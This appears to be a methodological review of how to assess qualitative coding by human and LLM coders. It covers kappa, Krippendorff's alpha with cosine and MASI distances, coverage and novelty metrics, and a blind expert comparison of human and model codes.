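Some papers appear in several rows. Grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory through repeated rounds of coding, is a surprising entry because its founding texts don't require agreement statistics.

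McDonald and colleagues recommend agreement statistics when coders apply predetermined codes, divide a large dataset or report how often a topic occurs. They see little use for these statistics when codes are only a step towards themes, or when the analysis depends on one researcher's long experience in a community. They also warn that pressure to agree can exclude the perspectives of marginalised people.

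They followed this advice in their own review. Two of them planned to split the work of deciding which papers were qualitative, so they first tested their agreement and got a kappa of 0.85. They didn't calculate kappa for recording whether a paper reported a statistic, because that took almost no interpretation. Skipping this check is harder to justify for a language model, because a model can make the same simple mistake throughout a dataset and having it code a test sample costs very little.

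### Reflexive thematic analysis

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke object to agreement statistics on principle. According to a Virginia Tech reading list, their 2006 paper is the default citation for thematic analysis, and their 2019 paper separated "reflexive" thematic analysis from versions that depend on coding reliability. In the reflexive version, the researcher's background and judgement help shape the codes, which change as the analysis develops. Two researchers can therefore code the same interview differently without either being wrong.

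In Chen and colleagues' summary, Braun and Clarke want to judge open coding by how the process reflects the data, not by whether coders are consistent. A high kappa might only mean that two coders had learned to notice the same things.

Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe defended agreement statistics in 2020, arguing that checking agreement can make coding more systematic and transparent and can start useful discussions within a team. These benefits don't depend on an interview having a single correct reading.

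In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) studied 919 publications that cite the 2019 guidelines and found that they often combine interpretive commitments with expectations about coding, agreement and validation. McDonald and Seberger would rather have researchers explain how they reached their understanding than rely on "pseudo-quantitative coding practices".

Language models have sharpened the disagreement. In 2025, Braun and Clarke joined more than 400 qualitative researchers in a statement that rejected generative AI for reflexive qualitative research. Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026), in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, also think that models lack reflexivity and awareness of context, but they accept them as tools for finding patterns and drafting a first synthesis.

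The reflexive objection is a good reason not to require kappa when a researcher interprets the interviews personally, but a much weaker one when a model does the coding. Researchers can explain how their training and experience shaped a reading, and readers can judge that explanation, whereas the reasons a model gives may be made up. A team that has an LLM apply a list of codes and then reports how many participants mentioned each one is doing deductive coding, even if it calls the method something else, and its counts need evidence that the coding was consistent.

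### Merging the codes of a whole team

One way to evaluate open codes is to treat the human codes as the standard. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026) compares each of a model's codes with the closest human code and counts a match if their similarity is above a threshold. Its "Match Rate" is the share of the model's codes that match. A code for something the human coders missed lowers the Match Rate, even though the purpose of open coding is to find new things.

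Chen and colleagues instead compare each coder with the combined codes of a team of people and models. To build the combined list, they first merge codes with identical or very similar labels. An LLM writes a definition for any code that lacks one. They then embed each code's label and definition together and calculate the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between codes.

In the last round of merging, codes less than 0.4 apart count as equivalent and codes more than 0.6 apart stay separate. For distances in between, the method also considers the codes' examples, meaning the excerpts that received them:

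adjusted distance = distance + 0.2 × (share of examples not in common)²

Take two codes with a distance of 0.5. If they have no examples in common, the adjusted distance is 0.7 and they stay separate. If they have half their examples in common, it is 0.55 and they can merge. (The formula printed in the paper uses the share of examples in common, which would penalise codes for applying to the same excerpts. The paper's text describes the opposite, as here.)

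A second penalty limits chains of loosely related codes. For example, "soliciting feedback" and "integrating feedback" are quite far apart, but both are close to "user feedback". Chen and colleagues lower the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.55 if the merged code would have twice the average number of examples, and to 0.4 if it would have three times the average. Codes that are close but remain unmerged at the end become "neighbours".

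Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at the distribution of distances and reading pairs of codes near the limits. They say other embedding models and research topics may need different thresholds.

### Coverage, density, novelty and divergence

The metrics start from a value v for each coder c and code k. The value is 1 if the coder has the code, and otherwise it is the share of the code's neighbours that the coder has. A code's weight w is the sum of its values across all coders. If two coders have a code and a third has only two of its four neighbours, the weight is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

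Coverage measures how much of the team's combined list a coder found, with more weight on codes that several coders found:

Coverage(c) = Σ w(k) v(c, k) / Σ w(k)

The printed formula leaves out w(k) in the numerator. Under that formula, the coverage of all coders would add up to 100%, but the published figures for five automated approaches alone add up to about 255%. Chen and colleagues also describe the metrics as weighted, so they probably used the version above, which includes w(k).

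Density compares the number of codes a coder used with the coverage they achieved:

Density(c) = (number of c's codes / number of codes in the combined list) / Coverage(c)

Novelty is the coder's share of the codes that only one coder found. Divergence measures how differently the coder's values and the team's weights are spread across the codes. It is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, and is 0 when they are the same.

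Suppose a human and two models code interviews about smart speakers, and merging leaves four codes with no neighbours. All three coders have "eavesdropping", the human and model A have "confusing settings", only the human has "family arguments", and only model B has "pleasant voice". The weights are 3, 2, 1 and 1, so the human's coverage is (3 + 2 + 1)/7, or 0.86.

| | Coverage | Density | Novelty | Divergence |
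|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Model A | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Model B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

These results depend on the other coders on the team. If three more copies of model A join and write the same codes, the weights become 6, 5, 1 and 1. Model A's coverage rises from 0.71 to 0.85, although its codes haven't changed, and model B's falls to 0.54. Adding copies of one model therefore makes its codes look like a consensus.

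The four formulas also don't take into account where the coders applied their codes. The results would be the same even if the human and model A had attached "eavesdropping" to entirely different remarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't directly test whether another coder could find the same codes in the data.

### Results from two HCI datasets

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 127 messages from the physics community and on two interviews about using LLMs with the programming language NetLogo. Each interview lasted about two hours. Four people had coded the messages and three had coded the interviews. GPT-4o coded both datasets in five ways. The coverage figures below are for the messages.

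| Approach | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Topic model groups related words, GPT-4o names the topics | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o codes a long section at once | 39.2% |
| The same, with codes grouped under categories | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o codes line by line | 74.7% |
| The same, with labels written as verb phrases | 76.6% |

In an earlier study by largely the same team, people who evaluated the approaches also found line-by-line coding best. That supports the broad ranking, but it doesn't test whether the algorithm merged the right codes.

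The comparison between people and models is less clear. The paper reports that the four people combined had higher coverage than any single automated approach, but the same list of results gives them 75.5%, compared with 79.1% for line-by-line coding with verb phrases. The five automated approaches combined did better than the people combined, but Chen and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that machines outperformed humans. Their caution is justified because all five approaches used GPT-4o and could raise the weight of one another's codes.

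The results on what each coder missed are more useful, because a researcher can take a list of missed codes back to the transcripts and decide which are worth adding. Chen and colleagues grouped the combined codes for the messages into 17 clusters, and the topic model produced no codes in six of them. When GPT-4o coded long sections at once, it found too many positive comments and too few negative ones. In the interviews, all three human coders missed a cluster of codes about participants' criticism of working and help-seeking cultures.

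Novelty was the least stable metric, though it is arguably the closest to the purpose of open coding. When Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement with three LLMs at five temperatures, novelty's standard deviation ranged from 8% to 65% of its mean. They recommend using novelty only to find unusual codes to read, not to compare coders.

### How merging changes the ranking

In the version of the paper accepted for publication in 2026, Chen and colleagues replaced density with a metric called overlap and tested each stage of merging on one set of online conversations, coded by four people and four LLM approaches.

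| Coder | Coverage, first stage | Coverage, after all stages |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, line by line | 47.9% | 60.5% |
| LLM, line by line with verb phrases | 48.3% | 57.1% |
| Human C | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| Human B | 14.1% | 20.4% |
| LLM, long sections with categories | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| LLM, long sections | 8.9% | 16.6% |
| Human D | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Human A | 10.7% | 13.8% |

After the first stage, which relies on labels alone, all four people had higher coverage than the two approaches that coded long sections. By the end, both approaches had higher coverage than two of the people, even though the coders' original codes had not changed. A study that reports only the final ranking could therefore make that ranking seem more firmly established than it is.

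The metrics changed most when the comparison included the LLM's definitions. The choice of LLM also affected the size of the results. Human C's coverage was 32.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.3% with the open-weight model QwQ-32B, although the highest- and lowest-ranked coders were generally the same. Coverage percentages are therefore not comparable between studies that merged codes differently.

The 2026 version also argues against comparing codes' examples directly, because coders may find the same idea in different passages. Choudhuri and colleagues did the opposite in TACT, allowing two codes to merge only if they shared excerpts. Shared excerpts are a poor test when coders are listing ideas from a long interview, since they may record each idea once, wherever it is clearest. But the excerpts have to match if the merged code will later be used to count how many excerpts mention something.

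Chen and colleagues also created deliberately bad coders. They told one to produce far too many codes, and its coverage and novelty rose. They gave another the right prompt but the wrong data, and its coverage fell while its divergence rose. Low coverage can therefore help identify a coder whose codes don't come from the data, but high coverage may only mean that the coder produced many codes. High divergence also needs interpretation, since a coder with an unusual background may differ from the team for good reasons.

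### From cosine similarity to human ratings

Two other projects started with similarity scores but also needed people to read the output. In one of them, *Use of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Qualitative Analysis*, a University of Waterloo thesis, GPT-4o-mini coded two social media datasets. The codes were first evaluated with measures such as cosine similarity, but these didn't capture qualitative distinctions well enough. The thesis therefore developed CReDS, a framework for rating codes on consistency, relevance, distinction and specificity without a second codebook.

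Between 74% and 83% of the model's codes matched human codes in meaning. Human reviewers found at least one appropriate code for 65% to 95% of texts, a fairly lenient test if the model gave several codes per text. The model's codes were also rated less specific than the human ones.

Cosine similarity is poorly suited to finding labels that are too general. When a physics teacher asked for a way to save and import experiments, one GPT-4o approach coded the message as "user feedback" and another as "import/export functionality". The second label tells a researcher much more about what teachers asked for. The cosine between two labels is the same in either direction, so it can't show which is too general.

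Perez and colleagues put similarity scores and human ratings side by side. They used five sets of survey responses about work, with 50 to 800 responses in each. For every set, researchers and two models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro, wrote three themes with short summaries. The researchers then identified the concepts in each summary and calculated an Inductive Conceptual Rating (ICR):

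ICR = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

TP is the number of concepts found in both the model's summary and the human analysis, FP is the number found only in the summary, and FN is the number found only in the human analysis. TN is the number of irrelevant concepts that the model correctly left out. In an example about climate change, the model includes three of the four concepts in the human analysis and adds a false claim about carbon taxes. TN is zero, so ICR is 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 0.6.

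With TN at zero, ICR is the number of shared concepts divided by the number in either summary, which is Jaccard similarity. Perez and colleagues describe the 0.6 as the share of the model's concepts that match, but that share is three out of four, or 0.75. TN is hard to define because a summary leaves out countless irrelevant concepts. Counting just five of them would raise the ICR from 0.6 to 0.8, so papers that publish an ICR should also report the four counts used to calculate it.

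| Responses | Human ICR | Sonnet ICR | Nova Pro ICR | Similarity to the survey responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Same F1 for all three |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.48 | Sonnet: cosine 0.89, F1 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.75 | Relatively high for all three |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Sonnet: F1 0.90 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.76 | High for all three |

The F1 here comes from BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match the words of two texts. With 100 responses, Sonnet's summary had higher similarity scores than the human summary and slightly higher scores than Nova Pro's, but the lowest ICR of the three. A researcher who chose the summary with the highest similarity would have picked the one with the worst human rating. One likely reason is that the similarity scores compare each summary with the survey responses. A summary can resemble the responses by repeating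 their common vocabulary, such as "policy" and "leadership", without reporting what people said about either.

The size of the gap between people and models is less certain. Perez and colleagues treat the human analysis as the ground truth, which gives the human summaries a large advantage. They don't explain why most of these summaries still score below 1.00. They also conclude that the models improve with more data, but Sonnet's ICR was higher with 50 responses than with 800.

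Perez and colleagues base the human analysis on Braun and Clarke's work but suggest checking it with kappa or alpha, which belong to the coding-reliability approach that Braun and Clarke distinguish from their own. The ratings also record each concept only as present or absent, so a summary that mentions stress in passing gets the same credit as one that explains it well.

### Matching the check to the claim

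Each of these checks can support a different claim about open codes:

| Claim | Suitable check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The coder found most of what the team found (coverage) | Chen and colleagues' coverage | Ideas that the whole team overlooked |
| The coder found something new (novelty) | Chen and colleagues' novelty, followed by reading | Whether the new code is any good, until someone reads it |
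| The codes are relevant and specific (quality of wording) | CReDS | Ideas for which nobody wrote a code |
| A summary contains the main concepts | ICR | Which participants expressed them |
| Coders apply the codes to the same excerpts (consistent application) | Kappa or alpha | Ideas missing from the codebook |

Metric names can be misleading. *LOGOS* (2025), an LLM system for grounded theory, reports a "consistency" score that compares how often each code occurs in two parts of a dataset. In the constructed dataset with the rare privacy code, the human and the LLM used the code equally often but had a kappa of 0. Similarly, a model could get a perfect consistency score while putting its codes on the wrong excerpts.

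Researchers who begin with open coding can still measure later how consistently codes are applied. They can merge everyone's codes into a codebook, write definitions, and have two coders apply it separately. Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* advises setting aside material for this that the coders have not yet discussed. If the new codebook included "humor", both the person and the model would have to decide whether it applied to each new message, so a "no" from the model would be a real coding decision.

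## Krippendorff's alpha with a semantic distance

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, which cosine similarity does not, but the form used so far counts any two different labels as a complete disagreement. Alpha works with any measure of distance between codes, provided that identical codes have a distance of zero. For free-text codes, researchers can use one minus the cosine similarity of the codes' embeddings. This lets them compare codes that two coders worded differently and still correct for chance.

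Alpha is still 1 − D_o/D_e. Observed disagreement, D_o, is now the average semantic distance between the codes that different coders gave to the same excerpt, and expected disagreement, D_e, is the average distance between codes paired at random.

### Weighted kappa

The idea that some disagreements are worse than others is much older than text embeddings. In 1968, Jacob Cohen published weighted kappa, in which the researcher weights each pair of categories by how serious it is to confuse them.

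Artstein and Poesio illustrate weighted kappa with two coders who sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks, which fall between the other two. The coders disagree on 12 utterances, six between statement and request (weight 1) and six between request and check (weight 0.5). Observed disagreement is therefore (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/100 = 0.09. Expected disagreement with the same weights is 0.49, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.09/0.49, or 0.82.

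Ordinary kappa for these utterances is 0.80, so the partial credit made little difference. Weights reduce both observed and expected disagreement, so kappa rises only if the coders' disagreements are milder than chance disagreements. Dai and colleagues' theme-level kappas for the password survey work in much the same way, with a weight of 0 for two codes under the same theme and 1 for any other pair.

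Weighted kappa is still common for ordered scales. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on persuasion and manipulation in teenagers' communication, uses it for ratings such as how severe the consequences of a message would be. Its weights grow with the square of the distance between ratings, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

### Sets of codes

Interview excerpts often have several codes, and two coders may agree on only some of them. *Computing Reliability for Coreference Annotation* (Passonneau, 2004) addresses a similar problem in linguistics, where coders mark all the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. Most coders miss a few, so their sets rarely match exactly. Passonneau's distance is 0 if the sets are identical, 1/3 if one contains the other, 2/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 1 if they have nothing in common.

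Passonneau refined this in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (2006). MASI distance also takes account of how many codes the sets share:

distance = 1 − Jaccard similarity × overlap weight

The overlap weight is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 for partial overlap and 0 for no overlap. In the music survey, the human and GPT-3.5 coded one response as "Positive", "Relaxing" and "sleep-inducing", and the third coder left out "Positive". The Jaccard similarity is 2/3 and the overlap weight is 2/3, so the distance is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. (Artstein and Poesio print a different formula under the same name, which would give 0.11, so a paper that uses MASI should state its formula.)

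In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) use alpha with MASI distance to measure agreement between LLM coders. They divided 668 workplace interviews into 13,166 short passages. Eight models each coded the passages three times, using a codebook written by Claude Opus 4.8. Alpha between runs of the same model averaged 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Alpha between different models was only 0.66 to 0.72, depending on the interview topic.

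This calculation counts two empty sets as agreement, which is reasonable if both models labeled the passage as having no applicable code. However, Tamme and colleagues also recorded a passage as empty when a model left it out of its answer, so two failures to code a passage could count as agreement.

Each model also wrote its own codebook for each topic. On workload, for example, Opus had separate codes for working hours and for protected time and recovery, while GPT-4.1 had broader ones. MASI can't compare coding across these codebooks because it treats any two codes with different names as unrelated. A semantic distance could give partial credit for codes with similar meanings, which would make it most useful when coders don't share a codebook.

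Alpha with a cosine distance does not yet seem to be in regular use with LLM coders.

### Alpha for free text

Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, tested alpha on seven tasks with very many possible answers, such as drawing boxes around objects in images. They estimated expected disagreement by comparing answers to different items. Their free-text data were 2,490 English translations of 250 Japanese sentences, so expected disagreement was the average distance between translations of different sentences.

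They calculated alpha with four distances. Levenshtein counts word edits, BLEU and GLEU compare short sequences of words, and BERTScore uses embeddings.

| Distance | Alpha | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| GLEU | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The translations are the same in every row, yet alpha ranges from 0.17 to 0.45. All four values are far below Krippendorff's limit of 0.667, although Braylan and colleagues consider the translations acceptable. Two good translations of a sentence can use quite different words, so their distance is rarely close to zero, and free-text codes have the same problem.

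Braylan and colleagues also object that alpha compares only average distances. They propose σ, the share of same-item distances that are clearly smaller than chance would produce, meaning smaller than about 95% of different-item distances. With BERTScore as the distance measure, σ was 90% for translations of the same sentence.

σ is easier to interpret than alpha for free text, but it does not suit a short codebook. With three equally common codes, a third of random pairs are identical, so even a perfect match is not unusual enough to count and σ would be 0 for coders who always agreed.

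They also warn about the choice of distance. Alpha is higher with Levenshtein than with BLEU or GLEU, although translation researchers regard Levenshtein as the crudest of the four distances. A researcher therefore shouldn't try several embedding models and keep the one with the highest alpha. Braylan and colleagues recommend choosing the distance that best separates same-item pairs from different-item pairs, which for the translations was BERTScore.

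### The same cosine with two baselines

Suppose the codes that a human and an LLM gave to the same excerpts have an average cosine similarity of 0.89. What this means depends on the average for random pairs:

| Same excerpt | Random pairs | D_o | D_e | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1 − 0.11/0.20 = 0.45 |
| 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1 − 0.11/0.12 = 0.08 |

In the top row, the two coders' codes for an excerpt are much closer to each other than random codes are. In the bottom row, pairing the human's code for one excerpt with the LLM's code for another would give nearly the same similarity, so the coders barely agree about individual excerpts. If a paper reported only the 0.89, readers could not tell which case applied.

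Alpha is also sensitive to small errors in the same-excerpt average when the baseline is high. If that average were 0.90 instead of 0.89, alpha would rise from 0.45 to 0.50 in the top row and from 0.08 to 0.17 in the bottom row.

### Why the baseline cancels

In the earlier model of embeddings in a narrow cone, cosine similarity is b + (1 − b)r, where b is the share common to all texts and r is the similarity of the rest. The distance is then

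1 − cos = (1 − b)(1 − r)

The factor (1 − b) appears in both D_o and D_e, so it cancels, and alpha doesn't depend on the size of the shared part. Real embeddings don't fit this pattern exactly, but this cancellation is the main reason to prefer alpha to an uncorrected average.

Alpha with this distance can also be interpreted in terms of variance. Artstein and Poesio show that when codes are numbers and the distance is the squared difference, alpha is one minus the variance within items divided by the total variance. The same result holds for embeddings of length 1, because the squared distance between two of them is 2(1 − cos). An alpha of 0.45 means that the variance of codes within excerpts is 55% of the variance across the whole dataset.

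Braylan and colleagues assume that a distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. One minus cosine similarity breaks this rule. Two vectors at right angles are 1 apart, but each is only 0.29 from the vector halfway between them. This is probably not a serious objection to using it in alpha, since alpha has always used squared differences for numerical codes, and they break the rule too.

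### Two codes and three codes

With only two labels, as in the constructed dataset, the embedding has no effect on alpha, because every disagreement has the same distance and that distance cancels out of D_o/D_e.

With three labels, it matters which ones the coders confuse. Suppose two coders sort 90 answers about passwords into "Notes", "Digital Notes" and "Memory", and each uses every code 30 times. The cosine similarity is 0.8 between the two kinds of notes and 0.4 between either of them and "Memory". The coders disagree on 18 answers:

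| The 18 disagreements | Ordinary alpha | Alpha with cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| All between "Notes" and "Digital Notes" | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| All between "Notes" and "Memory" | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Alpha with the cosine distance is higher when the coders confuse similar codes, which is often what a researcher wants. But suppose the two kinds of notes were "trusts password managers" and "does not trust password managers". Embedding models often give opposites a high similarity, and if the similarity here is also 0.8, alpha is again 0.87. The coders would have reversed the participant's view in 18 answers, and the semantic distance would count those as minor disagreements.

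The chance correction can't fix this because it changes the baseline, not the order of the distances. With a short codebook, the researcher can avoid the problem by setting the distances by hand, as in weighted kappa. Three codes need three distances, but 20 codes need 190, and free-text codes may need a new one for every pair. Embeddings save the most work with large codebooks and free-text codes, but those are also the cases where their distances are hardest to check.

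### Choosing the random pairs

Expected disagreement depends on which codes are in the random pairs. Suppose a researcher has two surveys of equal size, one about passwords and one about music. In each, codes for the same answer have an average cosine of 0.89 and random pairs average 0.88, so alpha is 0.08. If the researcher combines the surveys, about half of the random pairs contain a password code and a music code. If these mixed pairs average 0.80, the average for all random pairs falls to 0.84 and alpha rises to 0.31, although no code has changed. Researchers should therefore calculate alpha separately for each survey question or set of interviews.

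Differences in writing style can have the opposite effect and lower alpha. Humans often write short labels such as "Body language", while models may write longer ones such as "Lifelike gestures positively noticed". Suppose the human's and the model's codes for the same excerpt have an average cosine similarity of 0.56. For different excerpts, the average is 0.40 between a human code and a model code, and 0.60 between two codes by the same coder, because their style is similar. Alpha pools all the codes, so its baseline is about 0.50, which gives an alpha of 0.12. If the baseline used only pairs of one human code and one model code, as in weighted kappa, it would be 0.40 and the result would be 0.27.

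Pooling seemed the better choice for yes-or-no codes because a model that overuses a code is making a coding error. A difference in style is not a coding error, so the baseline from human–model pairs seems fairer for free text.

Calculating that baseline takes little extra work. In the robot study, Markelius and colleagues used adjusted mutual information, a chance-corrected measure, to test whether the human and the LLM had grouped the same remarks together. They shuffled the LLM's labels 100,000 times to estimate the chance level, and the observed value for themes, 0.23, was well above it. They also averaged the cosine similarity of the human and LLM labels for each remark, but describe no such baseline. Averaging the cosines over the same shuffles would supply one. Similarly, *IMPACTeen* corrects for chance when measuring agreement on ratings, but uses plain cosine similarity for free-text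 answers.

Uncoded excerpts need a rule too, because a blank has no embedding. MASI gives a distance of 1 between an empty set and any code. If unrelated codes are only 0.20 apart, that rule would make one missed excerpt count as much as five pairs of unrelated codes. Leaving out excerpts that only one coder coded would hide omissions, as it did in the LATA study. It is clearer to report ordinary kappa or alpha for whether each excerpt received a code, and semantic alpha for the excerpts that both coders coded.

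### No accepted cut-offs

Krippendorff's limits of 0.667 and 0.800 don't apply to a semantic distance. Artstein and Poesio asked coders to mark the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Alpha was between 0.45 and 0.55 when they compared the sets of marked words. It was 0.998 when they compared where the stretches began in the dialogue, because random positions would be very far apart. When they measured positions from the referring word instead, alpha was 0.167 for the starts of the stretches and 0.122 for the ends.

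In *From Variance to Invariance*, Huang, Weinig and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when students marked the causes of inflation described in news articles. Their most lenient distance treated two sets of answers as identical if the sets shared at least one element, and they conclude that such distances overestimate reliability.

Comparing the LLM with human coders would be more informative than using a borrowed cut-off. Two people could write codes for the same excerpts as the LLM, and the researcher could calculate semantic alpha between the two people and between each person and the LLM. If alpha is 0.50 between the people and 0.45 between the LLM and each of them, the LLM's codes are about as close to each person's as the two people's codes are to each other, at least according to that embedding model. Repeating the calculation with another embedding model would show whether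 the result depends on the choice of model.

### An agreement statistic that uses cosine similarity

Krippendorff's alpha with a cosine distance measures agreement between independent coders. Calculating it requires a record of which code each coder gave to each excerpt, so two codebooks or two theme summaries are not enough. Dai and colleagues' cosine similarity of 0.89 compared codebooks, so it can't be converted into an alpha with any choice of baseline.

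However, cosine similarity still determines what counts as agreement. Under ordinary alpha, coders agree if they chose the same code, whereas under the semantic version they agree to the extent that an embedding model places their codes close together. That closeness may reflect a shared topic more than a shared interpretation. A paper should therefore name the embedding model and report D_o and D_e alongside alpha, so that readers can tell whether a low value comes from dissimilar codes or from high baseline similarity.

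## Blind expert comparison of human and model coding

Comparing a model's codes with people's shows whether they code alike, but not whose coding is better. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five LLMs code the same messages from teachers. An expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing their source. The models agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with one another, yet the expert preferred the models' coding almost as often as the people's.

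### Three people, five models and 72 codes

The 2,560 messages came from an AI platform that supports schoolteachers. The codebook has 72 codes, such as "Grading", "Unit Planning" and "Tiered Scaffolding" (support adapted to students at different levels). A message can have any number of codes and has about two on average. In three rounds of calibration, the human coders discussed their results and recorded decisions about borderline cases. They also wrote the code definitions that the models received. Every model got the same prompt and coded one message at a time.

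Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes two coders share on a message divided by the number of distinct codes they used between them. If each coder gives a message two codes and they have one in common, the similarity is 1/3. The three human coders averaged 0.52 with one another on the about 285 messages they had all coded. Human-model pairs averaged 0.30. A researcher who looked only at agreement would conclude that the models coded much worse than the people.

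### Jaccard similarity or kappa

Liu and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity because a coder leaves about 97% of the codes off any message, and they didn't want the codes that both coders left off to dominate the result. This is a good reason to reject percent agreement, because in the example with one shared code, the two coders make the same decision on 70 of the 72 codes, or 97%.

Kappa already deals with this problem. Expected agreement in the example is (2/72)² + (70/72)² = 0.9460, so kappa is (0.9722 − 0.9460)/(1 − 0.9460), or 0.49. When shared absences are very common, kappa comes close to positive agreement, which ignores them. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrates this with a table whose positive agreement is 0.849. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 shared absences and climbs towards 0.849 as their number increases. Positive agreement in turn depends only on Jaccard similarity, J:

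F = 2J/(1 + J)

With a long codebook of rare codes, kappa and Jaccard similarity usually give the same ranking. The published overlap between human and model codes implies a kappa of about 0.34 for the model that agreed least with the human coders and 0.46 for the one that agreed most. The human coders' Jaccard similarity of 0.52 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.65.

Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for chance, but that matters little here because two coders who each picked two of 72 equally common codes at random would average only about 0.02. It can matter a lot for a common code. If two coders each apply a code to a random 90% of excerpts, both will apply it to 81% and at least one will apply it to 99%. Jaccard similarity over the excerpts is then 0.82, although kappa is 0.

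Researchers can correct Jaccard similarity for chance by using one minus its value as the distance in Krippendorff's alpha, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) uses a Jaccard-based distance in weighted kappa. If chance similarity in the teacher data is 0.02, alpha is 1 − 0.48/0.98 = 0.51 among the people and 1 − 0.70/0.98 = 0.29 between people and models. Chance similarity would be higher if some codes were much more common than others, but even at 0.10, alpha would be 0.47 and 0.22. The gap between people and models would have been about as large with any of these measures.

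### The expert's choices

The expert had a doctorate in education, had taught in schools and had taken no part in the coding. For each of 855 pairs, the expert read two sets of codes for the same message and chose the better one, or said that both or neither were adequate. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a human and the other from a model, and the expert chose one over the other in 515 of these. The expert preferred the human coding 265 times (51.5%) and the model coding 250 times, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.537). The 95% confidence interval for the human share is 47.0% to 55.9%, so a slight preference in either direction remains possible.

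| Model | Jaccard similarity with the human coders | Expert preferred the model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.322 | 58.8% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.340 | 57.8% | 0.137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.330 | 49.1% | 0.923 |
| GPT-4o | 0.234 | 39.8% | 0.048 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.276 | 37.3% | 0.013 |

The even split overall depends on which models were included. The expert preferred the first three models' coding to human coding in 55% of comparisons, but preferred the last two models' coding in only 39%. If the expert had been guessing, differences this large among the five models would be very unlikely (p ≈ 0.003).

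Agreement with the human coders still helped somewhat in choosing between models. The two models with the lowest Jaccard similarity were also the two that the expert liked least, and across all five models, Jaccard similarity and the expert's preference correlate at about 0.83. With only five models, the confidence interval for that correlation includes zero. Jaccard similarity was much more misleading for comparing models with people. All five models scored far below the human coders' 0.52, but the expert preferred the coding by Claude Opus and Gemini Flash to the human coding more than half the time.

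Liu and colleagues also ranked all eight coders with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each coder a score s based on the 801 pairs of any kind in which the expert chose a side. The probability that the expert prefers coder i to coder j is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Claude Opus had the highest score (0.351), followed by the best human coder (0.288). The formula gives Opus a 52% chance of winning a comparison between them, so they were practically level. Gemini Flash and GPT-5.5 came next, then the other two people, then Claude Haiku, and finally GPT-4o (−0.524). Opus would beat GPT-4o about 71% of the time. The paper's abstract says that two models ranked above two of the three people, but the results section shows three models above them.

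### Four patterns among the codes

Liu and colleagues then looked at individual codes, using cases where only one of the two sets contained the code. They calculated how often the expert endorsed the code, meaning that the expert sided with including it.

| Code | Jaccard similarity | Endorsed when only a human used it | Endorsed when only a model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Education (IEP) | 0.53, human and model | 64% | 64% |
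| ELA Skills Development | 0.48, between humans | 30% | 61% |
| Entire Lesson Planning | 0.50, between humans | 32% | 56% |
| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 0.15, human and model | 23% | 65% |
| Tiered Scaffolding | Low, human and model | 86% | 27% |
| Generate Summative Assessments | Low, human and model | 75% | 21% |

For "Special Education (IEP)", people and models usually agreed, and when they didn't, the expert endorsed each equally often. Liu and colleagues consider codes like this suitable for automation.

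"ELA Skills Development" (English language arts) shows the second pattern. The human coders agreed fairly well by the standards of this codebook (0.48), but the expert endorsed the code twice as often when only a model had used it. A researcher who saw only the human agreement score might treat the human coding as a sound standard and count the models' departures from it as errors.

In the other two patterns, people and models rarely agreed. The expert favoured the models on some codes and the people on others, so a researcher could not tell from low agreement alone which coding to trust. The expert usually approved when the models applied "Inquiry and Deep Questions" to messages where the people had not. But the models also applied "Tiered Scaffolding" to many messages where the expert thought it didn't belong. Liu and colleagues explain that this code depends on what a teacher intends,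 which the message may not state.

### Shared bias among human coders

Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared a conservative bias and used codes such as "ELA Skills Development" too sparingly. The figures only partly support this explanation. Coders who use a code sparingly should reserve it for the clearest cases, but the expert endorsed only 30% of the cases in which a human had used the code and a model had not. The humans and the models seem to have disagreed about what the code covered, and the expert's view was usually closer to the models'.

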